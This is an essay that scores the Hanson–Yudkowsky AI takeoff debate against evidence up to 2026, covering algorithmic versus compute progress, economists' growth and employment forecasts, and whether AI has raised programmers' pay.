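Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the value of accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at Go without studying any human games. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for rapid progress in narrow tools. Later language models are much broader, and they learn from a large share of everything people have written.

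### Readers who scored it differently

One reader would have credited Yudkowsky with being right about knowledge sharing, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch and discard the old one. Others replied that researchers can sometimes combine what two networks have learned by averaging their internal numbers. This works for language models as well as image generators, but the networks generally must have shared their early training. A developer can also train one model on another's answers, which passes on some of its abilities. Methods spread easily between projects, as Hanson expected, but it is much less clear that he was right about learned knowledge.

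Another reader reread the debate and thought Yudkowsky came off better. This reader considered Yudkowsky's dismissal of large, simple neural networks a major mistake, but one he could correct without giving up the rest of his argument, and found Hanson's position hard to defend at all. A third reader thought Hanson's approach implied that deep learning could not work, because Hanson expected each skill to need its own engineering.

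A more general complaint was that predictions are of little use if people still argue about the result after the date has passed. One commenter compared the skill of writing such predictions to astrology. The comparison is fair for the prediction about insights but too harsh for the one about Cyc, which few people now dispute.

The best objection was to the verdict on computing power. It involved a thought experiment that compares sending a warehouse of modern chips back to 2008 with sending back the last decade's research papers. One reader thought scientists with the papers would have got a long way on the computers they had, and would have bought more once they knew what to do with them. The reviewer doubted this, because even the most frugal AI companies of 2023 used machines that would have been the best in the world in 2008. If better algorithms make computing power more useful, and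 more computing power makes better algorithms more useful, then the progress can't be credited to just one of them.

### Algorithms against computing power, again

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since provided evidence for Yudkowsky's side. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. Outsiders typically overestimated the computing power used to train these models.

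Kaplan also compares models' pretraining loss with their scores on an index of capabilities. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o. The difference came mainly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This would have surprised someone in 2023 who expected progress to come only from larger pretraining runs. But reinforcement learning also takes computing power, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from better methods alone.

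They also don't support Yudkowsky's guess that a desktop computer could run a mind. At 50 billion operations a second, a computer from 2008 would take about 63 million years to do 10^26 operations. Running a mind takes far less computing power than training one, though, and by 2023 people could run small language models at home. But those models were much worse than the best ones and couldn't go on learning as a person does. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which algorithms work.

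What "algorithmic progress" includes also matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of the published training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and better model designs and training methods helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their combined effect was equivalent to a 44-fold increase, or nearly a doubling every year. The larger part came from gathering and filtering human writing, which is closer to Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge than to Yudkowsky's on the design of minds.

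Patel and Han warn against reading too much into this. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions. Careful filtering may help large models less, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Better designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar point about engineering. Keeping ever larger groups of chips busy takes constant work, but outsiders see only that a company used more computing power, so they credit the hardware.

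Hanson was right that AI would need vastly more computing power than Yudkowsky thought, but Yudkowsky was right that better methods could bring large gains without a matching increase in hardware. Yudkowsky's point matters more for foom, because a system can change its methods much faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

Anthropic's redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are new evidence that one company's methods can work on other companies' systems, because a company would have no reason to hide methods that only worked on its own. Hanson was right that improvements can spread, but secrecy can still preserve a company's lead for a while.

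| Question | Point in 2023 | Point at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc be useful for AI? | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI come before ems? | Yudkowsky, narrowly | Yudkowsky |
| Could AI systems share what they learn? | Hanson | Undecided |
| Could projects use each other's improvements? | Hanson | Hanson, though secrecy slows it |
| Would computing power matter more than algorithms? | Hanson | Split |

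Hanson no longer leads on this count. Even his three-to-two lead in 2023 was only slight evidence of skill, since five coin tosses split three to two, either way, about 62 percent of the time.

### What economists expected in 2026

Economists as a profession have no comparable record on advanced AI, but they have now made forecasts that others can check. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Answering took participants eight hours on average. The economists were younger and more often European than the profession as a whole, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. The researchers also tried to recruit very prominent economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only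 two took part.

Each person considered three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** It can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid:** It outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and writes prize-winning books.

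An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and superforecasters gave it just under 13 percent. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly US growth if that scenario happens.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth in 2025–2029, if rapid | Growth in 2045–2049, if rapid | Range for 2045–2049 |
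|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |

The range runs from the median pessimistic forecast to the median optimistic one, with a 10 percent chance on either side. None of the groups came close to the 20 percent that Besiroglu and Clancy called explosive, let alone Hanson's 45 percent.

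The forecasts for work changed more. About 62 percent of American adults now have a job or are looking for one. In the rapid scenario, economists expect that share to fall to 55 percent by 2050, and superforecasters expect 54.6 percent. Roughly half of the decline economists expect would come from AI, equivalent to about 10 million jobs, and most of the rest from an ageing population. Economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent in that scenario, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. AI experts expect 8 percent.

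### Why rapid progress changes so little

When economists forecast growth without assuming any scenario, their median was 2.5 percent a year for both periods, barely above the recent rate. Their forecasts for the late 2020s were 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 with moderate and 3.3 with rapid. Weighting these by the chance of each scenario gives 2.5 percent, so the answers are at least consistent. The economists expected rapid progress to raise growth by about one percentage point compared with the other two scenarios, but a 14 percent chance of that adds only 0.14 points to the weighted average.

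The more surprising number is the 3.5 percent that economists expect if AI progresses rapidly. Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing, falling immigration, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some thought mass departures from the workforce or social unrest would reduce output. The researchers had reminded everyone that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation or custom might delay its use.

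Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth by 2030, but it does little to justify the same expectation for the late 2040s, when companies would have had almost twenty years to adopt AI that outperforms people at most tasks. If delay were the main obstacle, the forecast should rise sharply between the two periods. It rises by only 0.2 points, so the economists must also expect lasting bottlenecks. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, making 90 percent of tasks free eventually multiplies output by ten, which adds about 12 percent a year if it takes twenty years. Even an elasticity of 0.25 would give about 4 percent a year, whereas the economists expect rapid AI to add about 1 percent.

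They may be right, since "most tasks" could mean far fewer than 90 percent and machine work would not be free. But the slow spread of electricity is weak evidence for their view. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, while an AI that could find its own work, as Byrnes imagines, would need much less help.

Karger and colleagues also measured the sources of the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84 percent is individual economists' uncertainty, 16 percent is disagreement over what the economy would do in a given scenario, and only about 0.2 percent is disagreement over how fast AI will progress. The last figure is small partly because economists think AI makes little difference to growth. If everyone agreed that rapid progress would add only one percentage point, they could disagree completely about how likely it is and still give similar forecasts.

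### Have economists changed their minds?

Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a press report that most economists still see little evidence of AI disrupting the job market but have begun to take seriously the possibility that it soon could. Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* goes further, citing the survey by Karger and colleagues as a sign that leading economists increasingly include extreme disruption in their models. But the researchers surveyed these economists only once, so the results can't show that anyone changed their mind.

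*AI's phony war* says that economists have mostly not changed their views. The Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both expect growth of less than 2 percent a year over the next decade. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast 2.5 percent, higher than eight of the nine other forecasts in the comparison, but many of them were chosen because they study AI or technological change. Economists now discuss extreme outcomes more openly, but there is little sign that their central forecasts have changed.

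The survey closed in February 2026, before evidence emerged that AI research at Anthropic had sped up. Specialists had underestimated that speed-up too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15 to 30 percent for the year. METR has since estimated it at about 90 percent.

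### Programmers' pay

Hanson wrote in November 2026 that even an explosive improvement in AI's skill at mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the world economy, because he doubts that skill in those fields carries over to most other jobs. He thinks AI has done best in them because results there are easy to check. In case he is wrong, he would require AI companies to insure against disasters costing around $100 billion each, so that insurers who saw a high risk would charge enough to slow the companies down.

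Hanson tests whether AI has made programmers much more productive by looking at their total pay, which he says has not noticeably risen. How much this test can show depends on demand for software. Suppose AI doubles each programmer's output, and programmers receive all the money customers spend on software. An elasticity of demand of 2 means that a 1 percent fall in price leads customers to buy about 2 percent more.

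| Elasticity of demand for software | Change in total pay if the number of programmers stays the same | Change in total pay if wages stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −50% | −29% |
| 1 | none | none |
| 1.5 | +26% | +41% |
| 2 | +41% | +100% |

Total pay rises only if the elasticity is above one. Beck's *Programming deflation* describes the same two possibilities. Cheaper programming could mean fewer programmers because machines replace them, or more because it becomes worth writing programs that used to cost too much. *Will programmer compensation decouple from productivity* adds that a company has only so much valuable programming to do in the short run. If programmers become productive enough to finish it, the remaining work is worth less, and so is another hour of their time.

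The available figures also cast doubt on Hanson's claim that total pay hasn't risen. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, counts a record 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. With about 19 percent more developers, total pay would have stayed the same only if average pay had fallen by about 16 percent, but research cited by Karger and colleagues found no fall in wages in the sectors most exposed to AI.

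This doesn't show that AI made programmers more productive, because the number of programmers might have grown as much without it. Hanson may also have meant the period since coding agents became really useful. One of his readers put that period at about a year, and pointed out that companies had not yet been through an annual pay review or hiring plan since they began to adapt. On that view, it is too early to learn much from wages.

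Productivity could rise a lot without raising programmers' pay. AI companies might capture the gain by charging more for their coding tools, or competition might pass it on to customers. People in other jobs might write their own software without being counted in the figures for programmers. Another of Hanson's readers thought checking caused the delay, since colleagues may refuse rewritten software, even if it runs three times as fast, until they understand and trust it.

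Counting lines of code wouldn't settle the question either. In *Programmer "Productivity"*, DeLong believes Anthropic's claim that its programmers are writing much more code, but recalls a probably apocryphal story about a joint project between IBM and Microsoft. In the story, IBM measured its contribution in lines of code, while Microsoft was prouder of how much existing code it had improved.

Hanson is following his own advice by testing a familiar economic concept on a case close at hand. But he can't derive a prediction from the theory of labour demand without specifying an elasticity, how long wages take to adjust and who keeps the gains, and he specified none of these. A better test would compare programmers' total pay with that of similar professions that use AI less, and also track the price and quantity of software. If customers bought far more software at lower prices and programmers'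 pay still didn't rise, productivity could have risen sharply without Hanson's test detecting it.

### From today's AI to superintelligence

None of these results comes from an economy run by minds unlike ours. Their value as evidence depends on how closely each prediction is tied to the larger forecast. For example, Cyc's failure shows that Hanson misjudged a technology, but it is almost no evidence about whether ems would drive down wages.

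The spread of AI methods is more relevant, because foom requires one project to get far ahead. Suppose someone gives foom a 10 percent chance. They think there was a 90 percent chance that AI companies would have settled on similar methods by now if foom isn't coming, and a 60 percent chance if it is. Seeing that the companies have done so, they should lower their estimate to about 7 percent. A much bigger change would require evidence that is almost certain on one view and very unlikely on the other, but Yudkowsky's view allows for many ordinary years before the end.

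The reviewer drew a broader lesson from 2008, that forecasters should rely on concepts that have already made successful predictions. The verdicts give this some support, since they suggest that Hanson's use of economics has done better than his forecasts as a whole. His best predictions, about designs converging and improvements spreading, came from what economists know about how industries develop. His worst, about Cyc and ems, were judgements about technology that economics could not have given him.

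But those economic predictions came true in an industry whose researchers are human and can change employers. If AI systems take over the research, a company could keep all its researchers on its own computers, and none could leave for a competitor.
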